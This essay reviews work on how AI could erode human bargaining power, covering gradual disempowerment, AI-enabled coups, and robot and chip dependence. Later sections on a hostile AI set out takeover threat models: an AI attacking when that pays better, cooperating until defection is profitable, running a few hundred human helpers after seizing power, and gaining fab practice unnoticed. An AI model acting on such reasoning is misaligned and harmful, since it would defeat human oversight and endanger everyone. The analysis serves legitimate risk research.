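5. In the end people can no longer direct resources or influence what happens to them, even if no AI system has ever rebelled.

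Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably and still hold elections, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what to do and even what the law is. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are concerned with a deliberate seizure of power by a few people:

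1. Anyone who plans a coup today needs help from many soldiers and officials, and each of them might refuse or give the plan away.
2. Armed forces and governments begin to use AI systems for this work.
3. A head of state might make the systems loyal to himself openly. Someone inside an AI company might instead build in a loyalty that nobody else can detect, or keep the most capable systems for a small group.
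4. The group then uses these systems to plan the coup, disable its opponents and hold on to power, without having to win over the people whom the systems replaced.

This is close to what Arendt feared from robot soldiers, although software that plans and spies could matter as much as weapons.

The works differ most in who loses power and when. Drago and Laine expect people to remain in control of the states and companies at the top, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners and politicians might lose control as well, because any who kept it would lose out to competitors. A coup could come much earlier than either outcome, while most people still had jobs, since it requires control of an army and not of the whole economy.

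They also describe different ways people could lose their bargaining power. Using the terms of the invented example near the start, Drago and Laine mainly describe a better replacement, Davidson and colleagues describe cheaper force, and Kulveit and colleagues describe both. The remedies differ as a result. Giving everyone a share in AI companies might protect people's incomes, but it would not stop a general whose drones obeyed only him. Careful checks for hidden loyalties might stop him, though they would not save anyone's job.

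### Whether votes and laws outlast need

The best-known reply to the comparison with oil is Norway, which found large oil fields in the 1960s and remained a democracy. Its national oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti, as reported by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strong democracies did not. Guyana discovered oil much more recently, and Swenson and Schmoll find that it has not transformed politics there in the way the resource curse would predict.

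Drago and Laine accept the Norwegian case but doubt that many countries could copy it. Norway had a stable democracy, an able civil service and little corruption before it had oil. Venezuela had also been a stable democracy for decades. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, an American lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, describes how Hugo Chávez used Venezuela's oil money after 1998 to win popularity through social programmes, then ended presidential term limits and took control of the courts. Butterick argues that a country can lose its democracy while its government is being generous.

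Norway is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its government still needs its people. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue. Most Norwegian adults still have jobs, pay taxes and do work the country needs, and people staff its police and army. Norway shows that good institutions can survive when a government needs its people somewhat less, but no country has yet tested whether those institutions would survive if the government hardly needed its people at all.

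Pensioners come closer to such a test. Most no longer work, and governments usually spend more on them than they collect from them, yet democracies provide them with pensions and health care. They vote in large numbers, and younger people support them out of affection and because they expect to grow old themselves. So governments also look after people for reasons other than their economic usefulness. But pensioners rely on workers who are willing to pay for them, and on officials who carry out what voters decide. If AI did most of the work, the money would have to come from a small number of owners. The majority could still outvote those owners, as long as whoever controlled the police and the army continued to respect elections.

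Law can also preserve a concession after the need for it has gone, as it did for the Bohemian villages that kept their old privileges. A right to an income from AI profits, written into a constitution before most people lost their jobs, might work the same way. Drago and Laine would object that competition between states makes such promises hard to keep, because a country that taxes its AI companies heavily could fall behind one that doesn't. That pressure is real, but wealthy countries have taxed and spent at very different levels for many decades, and the high-tax ones have survived.

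Another criticism is that people could resist while they were losing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* as one of two scenarios, and points out that accounts of this kind assume technological progress continues uninterrupted as human power gradually declines. That is a large assumption, because while companies still need staff and governments still need taxpayers, workers who see their jobs disappearing can strike, and voters can elect governments that tax or restrict AI. Slower change gives people more chances to interrupt it.

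Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance but think it will be hard to organise, because the companies that gain from AI will use their growing wealth to influence the governments that people turn to for help. Butterick adds that past labour movements won their victories while employers still depended on workers. Both points suggest that people should act before machines replace them. Butterick ends by saying of the AI companies that "they need us more than we need them", at least for now.

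A few people who owned the AI systems and held power over everyone else might not be secure. Systems that could do every job could also design weapons and break into computer networks. Rival owners would have reason to fear one another, and some might need the public's support. The owners might also lose control of the systems, and any power they had gained by no longer needing workers would then be short-lived.

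### Whether owners would still need customers

A common reply is that companies need people to buy things. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so companies that replaced their workers would seem to ruin their own customers.

But a customer is useful to a company only because he has something to give it. Suppose the owners of all the companies in a country pay 100, in taxes or gifts, to people who do no work for them, who spend it on goods that cost 60 to make. The owners get their money back, but they have given away goods worth 60 and received nothing for them. As a group they would do better to keep the 60 and use the land, energy and machines for something they wanted. Drago and Laine expect them to do that. States would still want security, companies would still want to enrich their owners, and rich people might want to settle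 Mars, so firms could keep trading with one another and with governments while most human customers dropped out.

Individual companies can still have a strong interest in other people's incomes. A supermarket chain or a landlord with many small flats gains if the government taxes chip makers and gives the money to shoppers and tenants. These companies could be useful allies for people without jobs, though how useful would depend on how much political power they still had by the time their customers ran out of money.

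Butterick expects AI companies to provide people with basic goods directly, much as the owners of company towns once did, so that the public will side with them against the government. People would benefit because the companies needed their support. But they would also come to depend on the companies for food or medical care, as Polynesians depended on their chiefs' storehouses, so it would be risky to object to anything the companies did later. The US constitution forbids the government to stop someone's unemployment benefit because he has criticised it, but does not restrict private companies in this way.

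### What the fall in labour's share of income can show

If AI were already making workers less necessary, one might expect their share of national income to fall. The *International Business Times* reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share was below half.

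Kulveit and colleagues give a much higher figure, writing that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Their figure also counts some of the income of self-employed people, so the two are not directly comparable. The gap between them does not reflect a ten-point drop since their paper appeared in early 2025. The record low is meaningful only relative to earlier years of the same series.

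That comparison shows that employees are getting a smaller share of what the country earns, but not necessarily less money. If national income rose from 100 to 120 while employees' share fell from 50% to 49.6%, their pay would rise from 50 to about 59.5. The comparison also doesn't show why the share fell. AI may have contributed by replacing some workers or by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing. But weaker unions, higher rents and the growing power of large companies can also reduce the share, and economists were debating its decline long before people used chatbots at work.

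The share is an even worse measure of how much employers need their workers, because it reflects what workers receive rather than what employers would lose without them. A serf who kept two fifths of his harvest was no less necessary to his lord than one who kept four fifths. If every American employee stayed home next week, the country would lose far more than 49.6% of its output, because most of its machines and buildings would be useless without workers.

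Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average wealthy country in 2022, and Drago and Laine would see a much larger share as a sign that governments were coming to resemble oil states. The United States is still a long way from that. By Butterick's figures, its federal government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes in 2023, so mass unemployment would cut its revenue just as more people needed its help.

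## How much AI systems depend on human work, and for how long

A company that replaced all its office staff with AI would still need electricians. AI systems run on chips that wear out, in buildings that need power and cooling, and people still make and repair most of that equipment. Employers and governments could therefore stop needing most people's work long before AI systems could run without any human labor.

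In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, defined AI as self-sufficient if it would keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human dropped dead. Her definition covers the chips, factories, power plants and robots as well as the software. A program therefore doesn't qualify while people maintain the grid it runs on, even if it could do that work with robots that nobody has built yet. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and that it is more likely than not within ten.

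### Who keeps AI running now

People run the power stations and the grid, which contain many parts that break and that other people have to manufacture. An earlier essay by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made this point and put the working life of the graphics chips that AI runs on at about five to seven years. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that companies were still using many chips at full capacity after six, seven or even eight years. Even so, AI systems that could not replace their chips would probably run out of them within a decade or so, and would lose power long before that if nobody maintained the grid.

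Machines already do much of the work in chip factories. At Samsung, they handle most of the core production steps, such as moving the silicon wafers that become chips, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*. People still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings. Samsung has set up a team to hand this work to robots. It plans to evaluate the technology in 2027 and bring robots into its factories from 2028. Routine equipment maintenance will likely be automated first, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*.

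Other chipmakers are also turning to robots. Samsung is reportedly working with two rivals, SK Hynix and Micron, on common charging standards for fab robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that two four-legged robots at a GlobalFoundries fab in Singapore have walked about 900 km and made more than 90,000 inspections. In 2027 GlobalFoundries will become the first chipmaker to test humanoid robots. Its four-legged robots show that machines can take over looking for faults. Fixing faults is harder, and no one has yet shown that the humanoids can do it.

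Fabs also need machines that print circuits onto the wafers. Wiblin says these machines are so complex that the number in operation grows by only about 20% a year. At that rate, the number takes nearly four years to double.

Further up the supply chain, AI relies on work that few people connect with computers, such as mining the very pure quartz that becomes silicon. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, adds cutting timber, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre optic cables, and unloading trucks that may one day drive themselves. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee both guess that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, though neither has counted them.

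### How many robots there are

Factories made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling about every six months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work.

If output kept doubling at that rate, factories would have made about 21,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that nearly 25,000 were shipped worldwide, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, as well as a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of another Chinese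 industry body, who put China's figure above 40,000. The counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid, but even the lowest is close to the trend.

The supply of gears may slow this growth. Each main joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a gear unit that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million reducers of the planetary type a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so Denain and Rivière calculate that present supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year. They think suppliers can expand. If humanoids became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

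Making 10 million robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Companies would need some 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, so replacing human workers would at first require a lot of human work. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots, which could speed up production once there were enough of them.

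### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10%. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. In his experience, physical technology takes longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small robots that delivered lunches along pavements. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

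Lee and Cotra disagree about how much hands hold robots back. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for robots but picking something up without crushing it is hard, because a human hand has so many touch sensors and can move in so many ways. Cotra thinks that poor brains limit robots more than poor bodies do. Denain and Rivière mention one company whose robots have done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which is some evidence for her view. If she is wrong, robots will be slower to build as well as harder to design. Each hand of Tesla's humanoid has about 50 actuators (the parts that produce movement), and hands that complex could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance by adding bigger knobs.

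Lee worries more about repairs. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a million robots each break down once a week and each repair takes a technician four hours. The repairs would keep 100,000 people busy full-time. If each robot broke down only once a year, fewer than 2,000 people could do the work. Robots might eventually repair one another, but replacing a worn elbow motor is the sort of fiddly work Lee thinks they do badly.

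Chip making also depends on tacit knowledge, skill that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on these jobs by then, because automating them is profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error.

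Samsung is already recording some of this knowledge. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030* (Saleem, 2026) reports that the company shares live data from its fabs with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, and feeds the data to an AI model. Suppliers can then diagnose some faults without sending a technician. This supports Cotra's view, though machine readings leave out what engineers notice by touch or sound.

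Lee and Cotra also disagree about how strong a profit motive companies will have to remove the last workers. Lee doubts that a chip fab would run much faster without people, so its owner might save little more than their wages. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than the fabs can make, and that automation would help the industry build more fabs. Lee still expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If machines did 99% of the work and output then grew a hundredfold, companies would need as many people as before.

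Relying on people means paying wages, but it also gives workers leverage over their employer. In 2026 Samsung's chip workers threatened to strike and won a share of the company's profits that could bring each employee in the memory business about $400,000 that year. Saleem sees Samsung's goal of fully automated fabs by 2030 as a way to escape the union's leverage. The company has other reasons to automate, such as catching defects, but an employer has a special motive to replace workers who can stop production, even if they do only 1% of the work.

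Finally, AI might not need conventional robots. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems could direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds this hard to rule out, and it could happen before there were enough robots. Lee thinks such machines might take decades. He points out that engineers can build aeroplanes but still cannot build a bird that lands on a branch or a finger that heals.

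Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 shipments look like the start of such a rise. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's shipments for the year from 28,000 to 50,000. But Lee also wanted to see what robots cost and how easily people could repair them, and shipment counts measure neither. His twenty-year minimum now looks too confident, but his doubts about repair still seem reasonable.

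### Better researchers are not yet better electricians

Many forecasts of powerful AI concern desk work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

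If some predictions are right, AI could soon design a better robot than any human engineer could. It would still need people to build the robot and to keep the power running in the meantime.

Cotra separates research from production in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. By production she means the chips, fabs, power plants and everything else that AI needs to exist. For each of the two, she describes three stages:

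1. **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached this stage. If people stopped working on farms, the tractors would sit still and output would fall to zero.
2. **Parity:** taking away the AI would slow progress more than taking away the people.
3. **Supremacy:** progress would speed up if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can no longer help a computer.

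Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, if not already there. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as factories made enough robots and AI spread to more workplaces.

Even if AI systems could produce enough without people to keep running, they might have to run at a much smaller scale. Suppose they use 60 million chips that each last six years, so they need 10 million replacements a year. If the fabs could make only 2 million a year without people, the number of chips would fall until it settled at 12 million, a fifth of the original number.

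In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra said AI would probably beat the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and might do all the work of making more AI within a year or two. If Lifland and colleagues are right about when AI will surpass human experts, and Cotra is right about how long the rest would take, AI could become self-sufficient around 2030.

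The robot figures make that look too early, at least if AI has to rely on humanoids. Suppose there were 5 million working humanoids by the end of 2030, and each could do the work of three people because it didn't sleep. They would replace at most 15 million workers, near the bottom of Cotra and Lee's guessed range, and only if they could do every job. But Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary managers and engineers would run the expansion. AI that was better than all of them might find ways to build robots faster or to need fewer.

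### An AI that killed everyone

Some people who fear AI have imagined it killing everybody in the same second. The AI Impacts essay replied that an AI that did this would probably doom itself, because it would kill the people who run the power grid and make its chips.

The essay considers whether an AI could learn to do all this work first. To be confident of surviving, it would have to practise, and people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice its hidden goals. It might instead persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but it would need all of them, spread across many countries. The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. One that didn't care about its future might kill everyone anyway, as some murderers also kill themselves.

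One reader objected that the essay ignored ways an AI could reduce its difficulties. With everyone dead, for example, no homes or offices would use electricity, and an AI could take spare chips and parts from every warehouse. Cotra notes that AI systems could also make smaller versions of themselves to fit more copies on the same chips. An AI would not have to be self-sufficient on the first day if it could be confident of becoming so before its supplies ran out. But it would need some robots from the start to fetch spare parts.

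The essay's conclusion still holds for today's AI, which depends on people for too much of the work. Its argument about detection is much weaker now. It treated an AI practising chip making as a warning sign, but Samsung now wants AI to run its fabs and has published a schedule for it. An AI that meant harm could therefore get that practice by doing what its owners asked.

### From millions of people to hundreds

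The essay was right that an AI would struggle to control everyone whose skills it needed, but this gets easier as the AI needs fewer people. Cotra therefore wants to know when AI could get by with a million people, then 10,000, then a few hundred. She imagines people without special training wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do.

A rough calculation shows why it matters both how many workers an AI would need and how much training they would need. Suppose one person in 10,000 would willingly work for an AI that had seized power. In a world of 8 billion people, that makes 800,000 volunteers. If the work took a skill that only one person in 1,000 had, about 800 of them could do it.

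| People the AI needs | Enough volunteers if anyone can do the work? | Enough if the work takes a rare skill? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | No | No |
| 1 million | Not quite | No |
| 10,000 | Yes | No |
| 300 | Yes | Yes |

An AI that needed 20 million people would have to win them over or coerce them, and many could refuse. If it needed only 300, it could ignore what nearly everyone else thought, much as Hume's emperor could ignore the farmers as long as his guards were loyal. Earpieces would move an AI from the last column to the middle one by letting it supply the skill its workers lacked. Cameras would let it check whether people were working carefully, which past overseers found difficult, so force might work better than it did for them.

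Lee thinks a thousand people would be far too few to do the work AI depends on, and that it would take tens of millions. The work is scattered, so if AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when a machine jams, and volunteers in Ohio couldn't help unless they moved. But Lee agrees that an AI could, in theory, run a whole society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it.

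The date when AI no longer needs any human work matters most for the risk of extinction, because an AI that wanted to survive could not safely kill everyone before then. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world earlier and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The number of people they needed would then largely determine how many had any chance of bargaining with them.

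Cotra would like researchers to examine every step of AI production, find out what people do there, and track how the total amount of human work falls. A headcount would not be enough, because a truck driver is easier to replace than one of the few engineers who can repair a particular machine. Researchers would also need to record how long each step could continue if its workers walked out.

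## Whether AI's need for people could give them lasting leverage

If engineers can shut down a chip factory, its owner has to bargain with them. If AI systems ever ran their own affairs, they might have to bargain with people for the same reason, as long as they needed people's work. Some writers think such bargaining could keep the peace for a very long time, even if the machines did every job better than people. Others think it would last only until the machines could do without people, or could take more from them than their work was worth.

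### How trade could make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein set out the hopeful view as a game. They consider an AI with goals its developer did not intend and abilities roughly equal to people's, so that either side might win a fight. Under present law, the AI is its developer's property. The developer would want to switch it off or retrain it, since a system that pursues its own goals is worth less than one that doesn't. Both would stop the AI from reaching its goals, so it would have a reason to resist.

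Each side can either attack (try to disable the other for good) or leave the other alone. The table shows what each would get.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Each side gets 3,000 from peace and 1,000 from war, so both prefer peace. But whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if they attack, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. People have the same incentives, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI does not deter it, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

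A law against deleting AI systems might not help much either. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a law would give an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500, which is more than it could get by fighting, and leave people with 3,500. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, the law would fail. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. And if they left it alone, it would attack. Since people always give up something to provide this kind of protection, the AI would also have reason to doubt that they would keep it up.

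Trade can make both sides richer. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In the game, each deal is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading. After 1,667 deals each has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. A court can enforce a deal over one vaccine, but a contract not to attack would be worthless because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack.

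Even then, a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights while AI is still weak, to show that people intend to trade.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could also hurt each other, so the results do not show how a strong party treats one that cannot hurt it.

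One of their footnotes describes a contrary case. Portugal's Inquisition singled out the richest merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, and the country's trade suffered, but the Inquisition kept what it had seized. A country can lose by plundering its trading partners while the plunderers themselves gain. The game leaves this out because it treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another.

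### What a worse worker can still sell

People can trade their work only if someone wants to buy it. Economists have good reason to think people might still have something to offer a machine that does everything better, because they could have a comparative advantage in some tasks. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending its time on that task, even if it is worse than everyone else at everything.

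The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this idea to AI. Suppose an AI running on a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour, and less at any other job. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient and the human does something else, they produce less than $1,200. So it makes sense to hire the human doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive at the job.

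The example works because computing power is scarce and has a much better use. If the best alternative use were worth only $700, the AI would see the patient, since $1,000 is more than $700 plus $200. Technologists often tell Smith that computing will become too cheap for any of this to matter. He replies that cheaper AI makes society richer, and that a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It could repair its own servers better than people can, but it would rather pay people to do it and use its computing power for the search.

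Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that people would earn enough to live on. Smith cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages hold up until machines take over the last task that only people could do, then drop suddenly, though not to zero. Smith also assumed that people would own the AI and receive its profits, and one of his worries is that AI might demand to own itself.

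### When people's land is worth more than their work

AI needs chips, but it also needs energy and land, as people do. Suppose the energy that feeds, houses and transports the doctor for an hour could instead run enough extra computers to produce $400 of engineering. Her work in that hour adds only $200, so someone who cared only about output would do better to cut off her supply. Smith accepts this, and when he reposted his essay in 2026 he stressed that AI taking every job was less of a danger than AI using up the energy and land people need. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the world's power stations and let people starve.

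In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that trade benefits both sides but argues that this does not mean it would protect people from superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, later wrote a book with Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He works through an example in which two countries make hot dogs and buns. One is better at making both, but trading still cuts the work it needs from 26 hours to 25, and cuts the other country's from 50 hours to 45. His main reply to people who expect trade to protect them is that the example assumes both countries will go on existing. It does not show that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land.

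Yudkowsky points to what happened to horses after people had cars, and to Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. Smith explains that horses were replaced even though their food had become cheaper, because their stables took up city land and looking after them took people's time.

In the invented example near the start, *f* was what a strong party could get by force. *f* must include everything that party can take, not only the work it can compel. If willing help is worth 200 and the land is worth 400, the strong party will concede nothing, even though the weak are useful.

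Optimists sometimes reply that a very powerful AI could easily spare the Earth because it would have the whole solar system to use, but this doesn't give the AI a reason to do so. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

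Yudkowsky is right about that, but his figures also show how little an AI would need to care about people to spare them. Under Gilbert Roberts's rule, one party helps another if its stake in the other's welfare, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds what it gives up by helping. If an AI lost one unit of value by sparing the Earth and the people on it gained a billion, any stake above one billionth would be enough. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on his view that developers do not know how to make a very powerful AI care about people at all. If he is wrong, people might survive even if they were of no use to the AI.

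How soon AI and people will compete for energy depends on what limits the supply of chips. Smith observes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. This supports his view for the near future. Yudkowsky is thinking of an AI that can surround the Sun with solar collectors, and such an AI would hardly need people to repair its servers. Its need for their work would probably fade as its ability to take their land grew.

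People could also lose their energy and land without an attack if AI outbid them. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, and nearby households sometimes run short. Smith adds that growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions of Indians in the late nineteenth century. He expects governments to step in before AI does anything similar, which is plausible while governments still answer to voters.

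### Cooperating until it is safe to stop

An AI could also keep its bargains for years and then break them. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a player who attacks ends up with 5,000, however much it had earned from trade. An AI that had earned 6,000 would lose 1,000 by attacking. A real AI would presumably keep the 6,000 and add whatever it seized, so it would compare the value of an attack with the value of future trade.

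Suppose the AI expects people to be useful for 10,000 deals. At the start, those deals are worth 30,000, so it trades. After 8,334 of them, the remaining 1,666 are worth only 4,998, less than it would gain by attacking. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, which would give the AI a reason to attack even earlier. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation lasts in their game only if the game has no fixed end.

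Not knowing which deal will be the last may not keep an AI peaceful. If each deal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the AI can expect about 1,000 more deals, worth 3,000 in total, so an attack worth 5,000 is better from the first day. Salib and Goldstein write that if the players valued the future less, they would generally just need more deals for peace to be the better choice. But if they valued it little enough, no number of future deals would be worth 5,000. With these payoffs, peace is the better choice only if the chance that each deal is the last is below about 1 in 1,667. These numbers are invented, as Salib and Goldstein say theirs are, but any AI that expected to replace people soon would face the same choice.

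An AI with property could spend its earnings on the robots that would replace its human workers. Salib and Goldstein consider a similar danger, in which rights let an AI grow so rich that people have no hope of defeating it. The rights would then postpone a war and make it worse. Salib and Goldstein still favour granting the rights, because they expect a war almost immediately otherwise. Someone who thinks developers can keep such an AI under control for a long time has much less reason to agree.

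Even an AI that went on needing people might need very few, and the fewer it needed, the more it could pay each one. If it were willing to pay $10 billion a year for human help, it could give 100 million workers only $100 each, but it could give 1,000 workers $10 million each, enough to tempt most people to break a strike. A thousand indispensable engineers might instead organise and bargain hard, but they would have no need to bargain for anyone else. The AI might also force them to work, as lords forced serfs, if it could watch them closely.

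Being needed for one's body does not lead to good treatment either. People eat billions of eggs, and many of the hens that lay them live in cages. Salib and Goldstein mention that large-scale mistreatment of farm animals is legal and common, and that many shoppers will pay little to prevent it. A hen lays whether or not she is content, so her owner gains little by being kind. An AI that needed people to carry boxes might treat them no better, but one that needed their judgement would have more to lose by frightening them.

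### Why people do not trade with ants

People who expect AI to ignore or destroy us sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, thinks this comparison is misleading, because ants could do many jobs we would gladly pay for. They could clean the inside of pipes, look for leaks in walls and keep other insects off crops.

Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of something like sugar, so she guesses they would work for $5. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, it moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the cafeteria floor.

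Katja Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. We also can't get most of the useful work ants could do, such as cleaning pipes, by force, because killing them wouldn't get it done. AI systems will be able to talk to us, so they might still find jobs for us for a while, even if they became as powerful relative to us as we are to ants.

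Grace's argument is a good answer to the idea that great power makes trade pointless. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, because ants need very little that we want. We would be far less likely to trade with a colony that occupied all our farmland. Grace also concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can do, whereas ants can do things we can't, such as crawl through a pipe.

One of the deals she describes is really a threat. She suggests that if we could talk to the ants in a house, we might offer them honey in the garden, or just their lives, in return for leaving. Offering honey would be a trade, but an ant that leaves because we would otherwise kill it is no better off than if we had never existed. An AI that could talk to people could threaten them in the same way.

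### When people come to need AI

People may also come to need AI. Suppose that today AI systems would lose 80 if people stopped helping them, while people would lose 10 without AI. Ten years later, AI systems would lose 20 and people would lose 90. Mutual dependence would have risen from 90 to 110, but the power imbalance would have shifted from 70 in people's favour to 70 in favour of AI, or of whichever companies control it.

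Relying on AI can also weaken people's ability to do without it. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years and then handing it back to people because it has something better to do. By then the medical schools would have closed. People who wanted to switch off an AI that ran their hospitals would also have to wait years for new doctors.

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a light-hearted essay that compares AI with the slave soldiers (mamluks) of medieval Egypt, shows how servants can turn their rulers' need for them into power. Egypt's rulers spent ten to fifteen years training each boy they bought and converted him to Islam, then freed him and gave him land. They tried to stop the mamluks from building up power of their own by barring their sons from becoming mamluks and returning their land to the state when they died.

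In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih distrusted his own relatives, so he bought a thousand Turkic boys to serve as mamluks, or slave soldiers, and housed them on an island in the Nile. King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249, and al-Salih died during the war. His widow hid his death while she and the mamluk commanders ran the state. The mamluks defeated the French and captured Louis. When al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to take the throne, he threatened to remove the senior mamluks, and they killed him on 2 May 1250.

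Turanshah did not treat these men well, though his family owed its survival to them. That dependence made them a danger to him, and he seems to have threatened them for that reason. The mamluks prevailed because they had weapons and could act together, so their success is little evidence of what useful people could achieve without either. It better illustrates the risk of handing an army to servants one cannot replace, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues fear from military AI.

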